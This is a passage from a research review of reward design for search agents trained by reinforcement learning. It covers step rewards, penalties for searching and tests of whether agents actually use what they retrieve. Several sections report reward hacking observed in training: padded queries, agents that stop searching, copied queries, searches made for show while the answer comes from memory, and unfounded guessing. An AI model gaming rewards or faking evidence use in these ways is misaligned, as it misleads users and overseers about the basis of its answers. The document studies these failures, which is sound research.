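The random documents come from searches for other questions, so they are about as long as the real ones. IG-Search also replaces any notes on the documents. It adds the resulting bonus to AutoRefine's reward, but only for the tokens of the query. The bonus raised the 3-billion-parameter base model's average exact match over the seven test sets from 40.3% to 43.0%. When Liang and colleagues used an empty context instead of random documents, the average stayed at 40.3%. They suggest that the difference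 in length distorts the measurement.

IG-Search also reduced unnecessary searching. Its model averaged 1.3 searches for single-fact questions, compared with 2.0 for AutoRefine, and 2.4 for multi-hop questions, compared with 2.3.

The measurement is unreliable when the model already knows the answer. For the question "When was the Eiffel Tower completed?", a sensible query returned a passage that gave the correct year, 1889, but also mentioned 1887. The log-probability of "1889" was −0.42 with this passage and −0.18 with random ones, so the query scored −0.24. Liang and colleagues therefore ignore any value between −0.5 and 0.5.

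*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) measures the rise in the correct answer's log-probability under a separate teacher model. It uses potential-based shaping, a technique that adds step rewards without changing which strategy is best. In its standard form, each step earns the change in some score, and the score returns to a fixed value when the attempt ends. The step rewards then add up to the same total for every attempt at a question, so no strategy can earn more from them. IGPO has no such correction. In the example above, its step rewards add up to +0.2, and an attempt that ended with a higher probability for the correct answer would receive more, even if its final answer were wrong. With a 7-billion-parameter model, *TIPS* reports exact match 11.8% higher than with PPO.

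The probability calculations make each IG-Search training step about 6% longer. In a related method, *A²TGPO* (2026), they take 164 seconds per step, but the step is only about 3% longer overall because other work, mainly generation, takes less time. All these methods require a known answer, which limits their use for open-ended research.

### When a retrieval reward added little

In their empirical study, Jin and colleagues tested a simpler reward and found no consistent benefit. A rollout with the correct format but a wrong answer earned an extra 0.1 if the reference answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved passages. The table gives average exact match over the seven test sets.

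| Qwen2.5 base model | Algorithm | Without retrieval reward | With retrieval reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | PPO | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| 3B | GRPO | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 7B | PPO | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| 7B | GRPO | 42.0 | 41.0 |

Larger retrieval rewards lowered the scores further. Jin and colleagues conclude that the outcome reward is enough, because finding the right passage usually leads to the right answer, which already earns a reward. They suspect that the extra reward also keeps the model from learning some search strategies it would otherwise have learned.

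AutoRefine's reward produced a gain of 2.9 points, compared with 0.3 for the reward used by Jin and colleagues. The choice of model or data can't explain the difference, because both teams trained the same 3-billion-parameter base model with GRPO on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using the same Wikipedia copy and retriever.

AutoRefine's reward trains the model to pick out the relevant fact, while Jin and colleagues' reward only requires that the fact be somewhere in the search results. The starting points also differ, because Jin and colleagues had already added a format reward that greatly improved the 3B base model. AutoRefine has no separate format reward, but a wrong answer earns 0.1 only if the model has written notes in the right tags, so its reward may partly serve the same purpose.

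A comparison on the four multi-hop test sets shows how much the starting point matters. The results below are average exact match for the 3-billion-parameter base model. StepSearch was trained on MuSiQue, and the other methods on Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

| Training method | Average |
|---|---|
| Search-R1 with GRPO, answer reward only | 19.1 |
| The same with a format reward | 30.3 |
| The same with format and retrieval rewards | 30.6 |
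| StepSearch | 29.4 |
| AutoRefine without its notes reward | 30.1 |
| AutoRefine | 32.5 |
| IG-Search | 35.5 |

A format reward alone brings the model to about the level of StepSearch, without any labelled documents. StepSearch's large gain at this size therefore reflects its weak baseline more than the value of step rewards. Xu and colleagues found that small models rewarded only for their answers often learn to search exactly once. Several quite different changes to the reward seem to get them to search more than once. AutoRefine and IG-Search score 2 to 5 points higher than the format reward alone.

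IGPO gained 6.8 points of F1 with the 7B model over an outcome-only baseline that already had a format penalty, so the format reward doesn't explain its results. Some of the benefit of step rewards may come from more stable training, which other methods can also provide. Deng and colleagues stabilized GRPO without rewarding individual searches and reached 44.1% with the 3B instruct model and 48.3% with the 7B one, compared with 43.0% and 47.9% for IG-Search on the same models and test sets.

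Jin and colleagues' reward can also miss useful early searches on multi-hop questions. In the Lost Gravity example, the search that identifies Mack Rides as the manufacturer earns nothing unless a retrieved passage mentions Germany. StepSearch would reward that search for matching the first labelled document. IGPO would reward it if learning the manufacturer's name made "Germany" more probable.

### How models can exploit step rewards

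A passage can contain the reference answer without showing that it is correct. For example, a list of European countries with theme parks would earn the retrieval reward for the Lost Gravity question because it includes "Germany", even though it does not mention Mack Rides. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of string check for short answers.

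Checking the model's notes instead creates another loophole, because the model writes them and could list several plausible countries to earn AutoRefine's 0.1 reward without finding any evidence. *SIGHT* (2026) gives 0.2 for a similar match. Neither formula requires the words in the notes to come from a retrieved passage.

Rewards based on probability don't require an exact string, but they measure the model's confidence in an answer, not whether the passage supports it. A page that repeatedly mentions Germany for unrelated reasons might raise the probability of "Germany", and the accurate Eiffel Tower passage lowered the probability of "1889". IG-Search at least tests whether different documents would have changed the model's confidence, which a score computed from the original run alone can't do.

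These loopholes follow from the formulas, but researchers have also seen models exploit step rewards during training. IG-Search normally divides its bonus by the length of the query. When Liang and colleagues removed this division, so that every token received the full bonus, longer queries earned more in total. The model began writing needlessly long queries, and average exact match fell from 43.0% to 40.8%. When they penalized bad searches at full strength, the model increasingly avoided searching, and the average fell to 39.1%, below the 40.3% reached without any bonus. IG-Search therefore reduces negative values to a tenth of their size.

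*SAGE* (2025) trained a model to rewrite queries and rewarded it for how well the search engine ranked the results. The engine already did well with the original queries, so the model copied them until the researchers added a penalty for copying. In StepSearch, a keyword bonus sped up learning, but without the step rewards it could lead the model to write incoherent text.

Rewarding steps that look useful can also keep a model from finishing. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes agents that edit videos and earn a process reward for behaviour such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on their work. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agents kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a final result.

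One defence is to penalize extra steps. *PiCA* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward starting with the third search, and the penalty can grow with each further search. This discourages padding but also lowers the reward for questions that need many searches. *QREF* (2026), which trains a model to refine another agent's queries, penalizes rewrites that return empty or malformed results.

*HiPRAG* (2025) instead gives its process bonus only when the final answer and format are both correct. *OpenReward* (2025), which trains a model to judge long answers with the help of tools, applies a similar condition. Its model searched too much without the condition and too little with only an outcome reward. The condition makes it harder for a model to raise its reward with pointless steps, but a good search in a failed rollout again gets no reward. AutoRefine, like Jin and colleagues, does the reverse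 and gives its 0.1 reward only when the answer is wrong.

The video-editing experiment instead lowered the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30, which reduced the exploitation. The model had guidance early in training, when it rarely succeeded, and then learned from the outcome alone. Dou raised the weight of the step rewards throughout training, from 0.1 to 0.3. Between steps 100 and 200, F1 rose from 43.2% to 51.8%, but exact match fell from 24.2% to 15.0%. Dou did not test a falling weight, so the cause of the drop in exact match remains unclear.

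## Choosing between memory and search

An outcome reward is the same whether a model answers correctly from memory or after four searches, so it gives the model no reason to avoid unnecessary searches. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the published 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 base model and found that it searched on every question, including the 27.6% it could have answered correctly from memory.

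### When a search pays

Whether a search is useful depends on whether it changes the correctness of the answer.

| Answer from memory | Answer after searching | What the search does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Corrects the answer |
| Right | Right | Nothing |
| Wrong | Wrong | Nothing |
| Right | Wrong | Spoils the answer |

Under-searching means answering from memory in the first case. Over-searching means searching in any other case, including when the question has no answer to find.

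The model can't know in advance which case it faces, so it has to go by probabilities. Suppose its memory is right 80% of the time on some kind of question, and one search raises this to 90%. Over 100 questions, searching gains ten right answers. It pays only if each search costs less than 0.1 of a right answer. In general, one search pays when:

p(right after searching) − p(right from memory) > cost of the search

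For an obscure fact that the model recalls only 10% of the time, the same search would be worth up to 0.8. The drawbacks of searching are fees, waiting time and the computing needed to read the results. Lin and colleagues add the risks of reading malicious pages and leaking private data in a query. Most training methods measure these drawbacks only by counting searches.

### What GRPO does to a small cost

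A small penalty for each search is the obvious remedy, but GRPO's normalization can magnify it, just as it magnifies a small reward for abstaining. Suppose all four rollouts on a question are correct, and two of them lose 0.05 for searching. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.95 and 0.95, with a mean of 0.975 and a standard deviation of 0.025. After normalization, the rollouts that answered from memory get an advantage of +1 and those that searched get −1. A penalty of 0.001 would produce the same advantages. If one of the rollouts from memory had been wrong, the two that searched would have got about +0.54 each.

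Dividing by the standard deviation can teach a model to stop searching even when searching gives a higher average reward. Suppose again that the model is right 80% of the time from memory and 90% of the time with search, and that each group has two rollouts of each kind. With a penalty of 0.05 for searching, the average reward is 0.85 for search and 0.80 for memory. But all four rollouts are right in 52% of groups, and the searching ones then get an advantage of −1. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the advantage of searching is about −0.4. Without the division, it would be +0.025.

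### Rewards for using fewer searches

Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent*, propose IKEA, which rewards a model for staying within what it knows. A right answer earns 1 plus a bonus that shrinks with each search:

bonus = 0.6 × (1 − searches / 3)

A wrong answer gets a reward of 0.05 if the model searched and 0 if it didn't, which is meant to encourage searching when memory fails. A badly formatted rollout gets −1.

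Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, propose optimal tool call training (OTC), which multiplies the reward for correctness by a factor for efficiency. With PPO, the factor after m searches is:

cos(mπ / (2m + c))

Here c is the maximum number of searches, 4. A wrong answer earns 0 no matter how few searches the model made. When Wang and colleagues added the two rewards instead of multiplying them, the model raised its reward by searching less, even though its answers were not correct.

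| Searches before a right answer | IKEA reward | OTC reward (PPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.59 |

In the example where the model is right 80% of the time from memory and 90% of the time after one search, IKEA and OTC both give a slightly higher average reward for answering from memory. The average rewards for memory and one search are 1.28 and 1.265 under IKEA, and 0.80 and 0.78 under OTC. Under either method, the first search would have to raise accuracy by slightly more than 10 percentage points to earn the higher reward.

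With GRPO, OTC instead compares the number of searches behind each right answer with the fewest that have ever led to a right answer on that question. A correct rollout gets the full reward if it matches this minimum and less if it uses more searches. If a question always takes two searches, the model isn't penalized for using two. But a single lucky guess from memory sets the minimum to zero, and every later search on that question then lowers the reward.

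R1-Searcher++, the successor to R1-Searcher, also compares rollouts on the same question. Song and colleagues give a bonus to the right answers that used the fewest searches:

bonus = 2 × (standard deviation of the number of searches)², up to a limit

If four correct rollouts make 1, 1, 3 and 3 searches, the standard deviation is 1, so the first two rollouts get a bonus of 2 before the limit applies. If all four make two searches, there is no bonus.

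R1-Searcher++ also tries to enlarge the model's memory. A second model rewrites the documents retrieved in successful rollouts as reasoning that reaches the answer without a search, and the model in training learns to imitate that reasoning. Song and colleagues justify this by assuming that the retrieved text is entirely correct.

### Accuracy and search counts together

The next table compares each method with its baseline, which is Search-R1 for IKEA and OTC and the original R1-Searcher for R1-Searcher++. Accuracy is exact match for IKEA and OTC, and a model judge's score for R1-Searcher++. The test sets also differ, so only the two figures within a cell are comparable. The OTC figures are averages of the published scores on the seven Search-R1 test sets.

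| Method and Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy (%), baseline → method | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| IKEA, 3B instruct | 45.9 → 48.4 | 1.64 → 1.07 |
| IKEA, 7B base | 47.9 → 51.1 | 1.63 → 1.04 |
| IKEA, 7B instruct | 45.0 → 50.1 | 1.85 → 0.91 |
| OTC with PPO, 3B base | 29.2 → 27.4 | 1.72 → 1.02 |
| OTC with PPO, 7B base | 38.3 → 39.8 | 3.68 → 1.47 |
| OTC with GRPO, 3B base | 31.3 → 37.0 | 1.76 → 1.33 |
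| OTC with GRPO, 7B base | 34.3 → 36.1 | 2.04 → 0.87 |
| R1-Searcher++, 7B instruct | 52.9 → 55.2 | 2.30 → 1.61 |

The number of searches falls in every row, and accuracy rises in all but one. The exception is the 3-billion-parameter OTC model trained with PPO, whose accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 40.3% to 35.5%. After training, it searched about once per question on every test set, including the multi-hop ones. *AdaTIR* (2026) retested OTC on mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model limited to one tool call and also found lower accuracy.

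How much OTC saves depends heavily on the baseline. The Search-R1 model that Wang and colleagues trained with PPO made 3.7 searches per question, but the one Xu and colleagues retrained made about 2, and Huang and colleagues counted 1.6 valid searches for their 7-billion-parameter base version. OTC's headline saving of 68% would have been much smaller against either of the last two. The accuracy gains with GRPO are also hard to interpret, because OTC delayed the collapse of training, which can raise scores by itself.

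Huang and colleagues removed parts of IKEA one at a time, using the 3-billion-parameter instruct model. Their results show more clearly what the search reward does.

| Version of IKEA | Exact match (%) | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 48.4 | 1.07 |
| Without any search reward | 48.6 | 1.86 |
| Without the 0.05 for searching when wrong | 45.8 | 0.89 |
| Trained only on easy questions | 43.3 | 0.49 |
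| Trained only on hard questions | 46.2 | 1.44 |

(The published averages in the third and fifth rows are 43.2 and 41.9. Each includes one score that looks like a fraction printed among percentages, 0.21 for 21% and 0.35 for 35%, and the table corrects for this.)

The search reward cut searches by more than 40% with almost no loss of accuracy. It didn't improve the answers, so IKEA's lead over Search-R1 at this size must come from other differences, such as its prompt or its choice of training questions. Half of those questions were easy, meaning that an untrained model had answered them correctly from memory at least once in several attempts, and the other half were hard. The model learned to search too little when trained only on easy questions and too much when trained only on hard ones.

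The 0.05 matters more than its size suggests, because when all 16 rollouts on a question are wrong, it is the only difference in their rewards.

A model can search less on average without having learned when to search. The 7-billion-parameter IKEA instruct model learned this to some extent, averaging 0.67 searches on easy questions and 1.14 on hard ones. The base model of the same size averaged 1.01 and 1.08, so it had mostly learned to search once whatever the question, although its accuracy was slightly higher.

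The bonus accounts for only part of R1-Searcher++'s reduction in searches. On MuSiQue, the original R1-Searcher made 2.61 searches per question, R1-Searcher++ without the bonus made 2.37, and the complete system made 2.06. Much of the remaining reduction may come from an initial stage in which the model imitated its own successful rollouts, including ones that drew on memory. With Google instead of the local Wikipedia index, the two systems made almost the same number of searches per question on Bamboogle (1.70 for R1-Searcher++ and 1.72 for R1-Searcher), but R1-Searcher++ answered 76.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.8% for R1-Searcher.

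### Confidence and explicit decisions

Counting searches does not distinguish necessary searches from wasted ones. Another method, β-GRPO, measures the model's confidence in each query by the probability of the query's least likely token. A query whose tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 would have a confidence of 0.3. The method rewards a right answer only if the confidence of its searches exceeds a threshold. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way had a 4% higher average exact match than strong baselines over seven test sets, with 7.33% fewer under-searches but only 1.21% fewer over-searches. The small effect on over-searching is unsurprising, since a model can be sure how to word a query for a fact it already knows.

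AdaSearch treats the choice between memory and search as a separate task. In the first stage, the model attempts each question under two prompts, one that allows only memory and one that allows searching. Each prompt has its own GRPO group, so training never compares answers from memory with answers from search. In the second stage, the model answers each training question several times from memory. The question is labeled "yes", meaning that memory is enough, if the share of correct answers reaches a threshold, and "no" otherwise. The model then learns to reason about whether memory is enough and to predict the label, with a reward of 1 for a correct prediction. After training, the model makes this prediction first and then answers under the matching prompt.

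Lin and colleagues score these decisions with a separate F1 measure for identifying questions that need no search. Search-R1 scores 0 because it always searches. AdaSearch has the best score among the methods they compare and makes far fewer unnecessary searches than Search-R1, but its answers are slightly less accurate. The explicit reasoning also lets a user see why the model decided not to search.

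AdaSearch doesn't set a penalty for each search, but its threshold has much the same effect. If answers found by searching are right 90% of the time, a threshold of 80% is equivalent to a penalty of 0.1 per search. The labels also don't account for whether a search would succeed. A question that the model can't answer with or without searching gets the label "no", so the model learns to search for it anyway.

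*SAAS* (2026) keeps the penalty but applies it selectively. If a question needs no search, it penalizes every search in a right answer. If the question does need searching, it penalizes only searches beyond the necessary minimum, and if the need is unclear, it penalizes none. GRPO can still enlarge the penalty, but mainly for searches that were probably unnecessary.

### A request to search as a sign of doubt

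If a model is penalized for searching but searches anyway, this shows that it has low confidence in its memory. *MASH* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2025) uses this to obtain abstentions. It trains a model with a reward for accuracy and a penalty for each search, then treats a request to search as "I don't know". Unlike the abstention rewards that Wei and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use, this doesn't require training the model to refuse. It also doesn't require anyone to know beforehand which questions the model can answer.

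The penalty for searching determines how much a model must doubt its memory before it searches. If searching gives the right answer 90% of the time and the penalty is 0.1, a model that maximizes its reward searches whenever its memory is less than 80% reliable. With a penalty of 0.4, it searches only when its memory is less than 50% reliable. The penalty can therefore set a threshold for abstaining, much as the reward for "I don't know" does in other methods.

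However, the signal depends on the search engine used in training. Suppose the model's memory is right 10% of the time on one type of question, and searching raises this to only 15%. If each search carries a penalty of 0.1, the penalty outweighs the gain, so the model answers from memory and is wrong 90% of the time. Treating searches as abstentions works best where searching usually succeeds. It can fail on questions that nobody can answer, where abstaining is most appropriate.

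### Questions with no answer

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested how models handle such questions. Half of their 1,188 questions are unanswerable because they ask about something unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), assume something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?", where Georgia could mean the country or the US state). The right response to these questions is to abstain or point out the problem.

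Nine language models answered with and without a search tool that allowed up to ten searches. Xie and colleagues measured the cost of each right response, including appropriate abstentions:

cost per correct response = (tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) / correct responses

The totals in this formula cover all questions, including those the model got wrong.

| Average over nine models | Without search | With search |
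|---|---|---|
| Right on answerable questions (%) | 55.5 | 68.8 |
| Abstained on unanswerable questions (%) | 54.7 | 47.7 |
| Cost per correct response | 382 | 765 |

Search improved answers to answerable questions but made the models more likely to answer unanswerable ones. The average exaggerates the second effect because one small model, Hermes3-3B, fell from 60.8% to 27.5% accuracy on unanswerable questions, while the other eight lost only about 2.5 points on average. Cost rose more consistently. With OpenAI's o4-mini, accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, but the cost per correct response kept rising up to the limit of 19.

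One cause may be that documents rarely indicate that something is unknown. Only 13 to 22% of the documents retrieved for the unanswerable questions contained signs that the question had no answer. Models abstained on 89 to 99% of questions when all the relevant evidence was of this kind, but on 16 to 20% when all of it seemed to support an answer. The questions in the two groups differed, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. Still, several pages that seem to offer an answer are good reason to think that one exists.

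Changing the prompt raised abstention more than adding documents did. Including examples of appropriate abstention in the prompt raised the abstention rate from 50.2% to 63.4% across six models, and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than 2 points. Adding ten invented documents per question, each stating that the question had no answer, raised abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the documents ranked too low in the search results.

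These were mostly general-purpose models with a search tool attached, so outcome rewards for search can't be the only cause. But the training methods in this section do little to prevent the problem. HotpotQA and Natural Questions, as search agents use them, supply a reference answer for every question, so a model never sees a case where the best response is to stop searching. IKEA even gives the model a reward of 0.05 for searching when it can't find the answer.

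### Facts that have changed

The case for fewer searches is strongest when facts don't change, and the experiments supporting it mostly use such facts. IKEA, OTC and AdaSearch search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia during training, and R1-Searcher++ searches a 2019 copy. Their training questions come from datasets that are about as old. For a question about who holds some office, the reference answer is whoever held it when the dataset was made. A model that names this person from memory gets full credit, plus a bonus for not searching, even if someone else has since taken over.

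Suppose that 30% of the answers a model knows have changed since its training text was collected. If its answers from memory used to be right 80% of the time, they are now right 56% of the time. If searching a current source is still right 90% of the time, a search now improves accuracy by 34 percentage points, up from 10. But the model's weights are the same, so its confidence hasn't fallen, and a policy it learned from the old facts would keep answering from memory.

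Standard tests can miss this loss. When Xie and colleagues replaced a 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018, accuracy on the answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 71.1%, so few of these questions can depend on recent events. A method that searches less on such a test may still be unsafe for questions about prices, laws or office-holders. The memorization in R1-Searcher++ could worsen this problem, because it trains the model to recall the contents of the 2019 pages, including facts that were already out of date.

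*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tests the decision to search on newer facts. Its 400 multiple-choice questions draw on news from after the models' training data ends, and include some that the models should be able to answer from memory. Each question also offers the option to abstain. Five commercial models answered with and without their makers' web search, and their decisions to search depended partly on cues. Relying on cues is reasonable when a question mentions a recent date or asks for the latest news, but it helps less with a question like "Who is the company's chief executive?", whose wording stays the same when the answer changes. Users also can't easily tell when an answer from memory is out of date, particularly if the model presents it as the result of research.

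## Earning the reward without using the evidence

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can earn it without using anything it retrieves. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ReSeek*, asked Search-R1 what year the man who shot the Dingoes guitarist Chris Stockley died. Search-R1 answered 1985, but the man, Dennis Allen, died in 1987. Suppose GRPO samples four rollouts for this question. One searches for the shooting, finds Allen's name, then searches for him and finds the year. Another gives the correct year from memory. The other two answer 1985. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, so both correct rollouts get an advantage of +1, and training reinforces the answer from memory as strongly as the two searches.

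### When this is reward hacking

Whether a rollout counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer of the reward wanted.

| What the model does | If the designer wants only correct answers | If the designer wants answers based on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory without searching | Legitimate | Hacking |
| Searches but ignores the results | Wasteful, and hacking if searches earn a reward | Hacking |
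| Searches to confirm a remembered answer | Legitimate | Legitimate if contrary results would change the answer |
| Guesses | Hacking, if the answers should be reliable | Hacking |

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls the second case tool-call hacking. The model satisfies the rewards for format and correctness, but its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. The paper argues that this is easier with search than with a calculator or code interpreter, whose effect on the answer is directly visible. Some rewards encourage it, such as the one in R1-Searcher's first training stage, which gives 0.5 for making a search, whatever the search returns.

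Using search to confirm a remembered answer is harder to judge, because careful people do it too. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) contrasts this prior-driven reasoning with evidence-driven reasoning, in which the retrieved text can change what the model does next. The difference matters most for obscure facts, where the first guess is often wrong. The paper's method rewards a step by how much the retrieved evidence changes the likelihood of the model's action.

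Li and colleagues also give an example of guessing. Search-R1 was asked when the creator of the cartoon *Saddle Rash* was born. Its only search returned the creator's name, Loren Bouchard, but no date of birth, and it answered "1985", a year that appeared in none of the passages. The correct answer was October 10, 1969. The guess earned no reward, but neither would admitting ignorance. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that training with outcome rewards makes search agents less likely to abstain when a question has no supporting evidence.

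Accepting answers from memory is arguably reasonable when a task asks only for a correct answer, since a search would only add time and computation. Methods such as *SAAS* are based on this reasoning and are designed to correct unnecessary searching. But a user who sees a list of searches above an answer will assume that the answer came from them. Zheng and colleagues also object that a model that earns its rewards in training by answering from memory may never develop search strategies for questions it can't already answer.

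### Familiar questions

Most of the training questions come from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and similar datasets. Their answers are facts from Wikipedia, which is usually in a language model's pretraining data, often along with many other pages that repeat the same facts. Zheng and colleagues add that the pretraining data probably includes many of the questions and answers themselves.

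Even a small model can answer many questions from memory. Li and colleagues list a closed-book score of 28.8% on TriviaQA for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct model. Reward training without search raises the score to 44.9%, so training also makes more of the model's stored knowledge usable.

Training is affected even if a model recalls an answer only some of the time. If it recalls the answer in 30% of its attempts and its searches make no difference, 83% of groups of five rollouts will contain both right and wrong answers. In those groups, training will reinforce any queries that happened to accompany the right answers.

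### Closed-book scores

The simplest test is to take away the search engine and measure how many questions the model can still answer. This closed-book score doesn't show that the model relied on memory when it did search, since it may have found and used the same fact in a document.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applies this closed-book test to recent commercial and open models on four difficult benchmarks, counting a question as answered if at least one of four attempts is right. Scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% across 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5% on BrowseComp. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, since models had four attempts at each question. A model can also work out an answer from broad knowledge without having memorized that question.

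### Removing the evidence

A stronger test keeps the search engine but removes the documents that support the answer. If the model still answers correctly, it did not need them. *LiveBrowseComp* ran this test on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of labelled documents, leaving only the irrelevant and misleadingly similar ones.

| Model | Closed-book (%) | Search without the evidence (%) |
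|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| Average of six models | 26.1 | 6.2 |

All six models did worse with this search engine than with none. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and struggle when they can't find confirmation. But the search results did affect the answers, since a model that ignored them would have scored about the same in both columns. This is therefore not tool-call hacking as Ma and colleagues define it. An agent that drops a remembered answer because it can find no support for it may even be doing what its designer wants, if it then admits that it doesn't know.

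The result also complicates the finding in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* that agents were right only 2.2% of the time when they failed to retrieve the evidence. The models may be able to answer more of these questions from memory but abandon the correct answers during an unsuccessful search.

The queries provide some support for the confirmation account. *LiveBrowseComp* found that, for every model tested, the key information in more than half of the queries first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. But starting from a guess is not necessarily a fault, because proposing candidates and checking them is often the only practical way to answer a question with several vague clues.

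*Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document that the agent read, replays the rest of the run, and checks whether the answer gets worse, the next query finds less evidence, or the agent needs more turns. Over 23,322 documents from 1,000 HotpotQA questions, this causal measure had almost no correlation (−0.026) with a standard measure of how useful each document is for answering the question directly. A document that doesn't contain the answer may still supply a name needed for the next query. The test can miss dependence when two documents state the same fact, because deleting only one of them changes nothing.

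Deleting evidence can also show whether an agent withholds an answer when it should. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives an example in which one passage names Mara Lin as the founder of Cedar Museum and another gives her birthplace as Bellhaven. When the second passage was removed, a comparison agent still answered "Bellhaven" and cited the first passage. An agent trained with the paper's method, which targets this problem, replied that the evidence did not give her birthplace. Across four kinds of edit that changed the meaning of the evidence, the trained agent responded correctly only 69.4% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the comparison agent.

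### Replacing the evidence

A more specific test is to change a passage so that it supports a different answer. If the model gives that answer, the passage must have influenced it, because memory or chance is unlikely to produce that particular error.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, tested 15 systems this way, including Search-R1, ZeroSearch and two other search agents trained by reinforcement learning. They asked each system the questions closed-book and kept those it answered correctly. Then they supplied a document after replacing the right answer in it with a wrong one of the same type, such as *Uncharted* for *Tomb Raider*. One prompt told the system to treat documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. The other allowed it to trust its own knowledge instead.

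The table shows how often the systems switched from a right answer to the planted one on TriviaQA. The figures are averages over three positions of the answer within the document.

| Systems | Own knowledge allowed (%) | Documents first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models used through an API | 9.8 | 21.9 |
| Four open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) | 24.5 | 37.0 |
| Four search agents trained by reinforcement learning | 37.6 | 48.0 |
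| Search-R1 alone | 41.3 | 49.6 |

Search-R1 gave up a correct remembered answer for the planted one on 41 to 50% of these questions. This is strong evidence against the idea that outcome rewards teach a model to search for show and then answer from memory. The trained agents followed the documents more than any other group. (Following a false document is a serious fault of its own.)

The remaining cases are harder to interpret because a model that keeps its original answer may have ignored the document or may have read and rightly rejected it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, as Zhou and colleagues point out, because the groups use different models and each system has its own set of remembered questions. Since the researchers supplied the documents, the experiment doesn't test whether an agent would have searched for them.

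### Invented entities

Researchers can also rule out answers from memory by asking about things that don't exist. Li and colleagues built FictionalHot from a random 10% of the questions in the seven Search-R1 test sets. GPT-5 rewrote each question with invented names, such as "Lila Starling" for Taylor Swift. It also wrote Wikipedia-style documents about the invented entities, with new facts that became the reference answers. Li and colleagues then added these documents to the 2018 Wikipedia collection.

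The table gives exact-match percentages for Qwen2.5 instruct models.

| Method | TriviaQA, 7B | FictionalHot, 7B | FictionalHot, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 40.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward training, no search | 53.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One retrieval | 58.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| ZeroSearch | 65.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Search-R1 | 61.0 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| ReSeek | 64.0 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

Scores fall almost to zero without search, so the invented names do keep models from answering from memory. Li and colleagues note that their agent ReSeek, which judges each set of search results before continuing, scores almost the same with 3 billion parameters as with 7 billion. They conclude that FictionalHot measures reasoning separately from stored knowledge.

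Another result from Li and colleagues makes it doubtful that nearly all of Search-R1's usual score comes from memory. When they replaced the local collection with Google, ReSeek's score barely changed (from 6.1% to 5.9% for the larger model and from 5.9% to 5.5% for the smaller). They expected this because Google has no pages about the invented entities. But if ReSeek had been finding its answers in the invented documents, removing them should have brought its score close to zero. Either ReSeek rarely found those documents, or most of its few correct answers came from somewhere else.

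The ReSeek models trained with PPO from the base versions are two further anomalies, scoring 38.8% and 29.1% on FictionalHot while all other Qwen2.5 versions scored about 5% or 6%. Li and colleagues include both scores in their averages without explaining them. FictionalHot is good evidence that models can't answer such questions from memory, but it doesn't reliably show how well search agents use documents until these scores are explained.

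### Facts that are too new to remember

Recent facts serve the same purpose as invented ones, and an agent can look them up on the real web. Before these agents existed, *AntiLeakBench* (2024) compared models on facts from before and after their knowledge cutoffs.

*LiveBrowseComp* contains 335 questions that each depend on a fact published in the 90 days before its construction. The facts come from sources such as film databases, sports results and reports of software vulnerabilities. The benchmark excludes widely reported events. Closed-book accuracy was below 2% for every model. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points below their scores on BrowseComp.

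People with only web search solved about the same share of both sets (30% of BrowseComp and 31% of *LiveBrowseComp*), so harder questions don't obviously explain the drop. However, the drop measures everything that a model's prior knowledge contributes, including legitimate help such as suggesting a good first query. Search engines may also index recent, obscure pages less completely, which could account for part of the drop. The new questions will become familiar too once later models train on text that contains the answers.

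Most of these models are general-purpose, so neither this drop nor the results with the evidence removed can show what outcome rewards alone do to a search agent.

### DeepResearcher's filter

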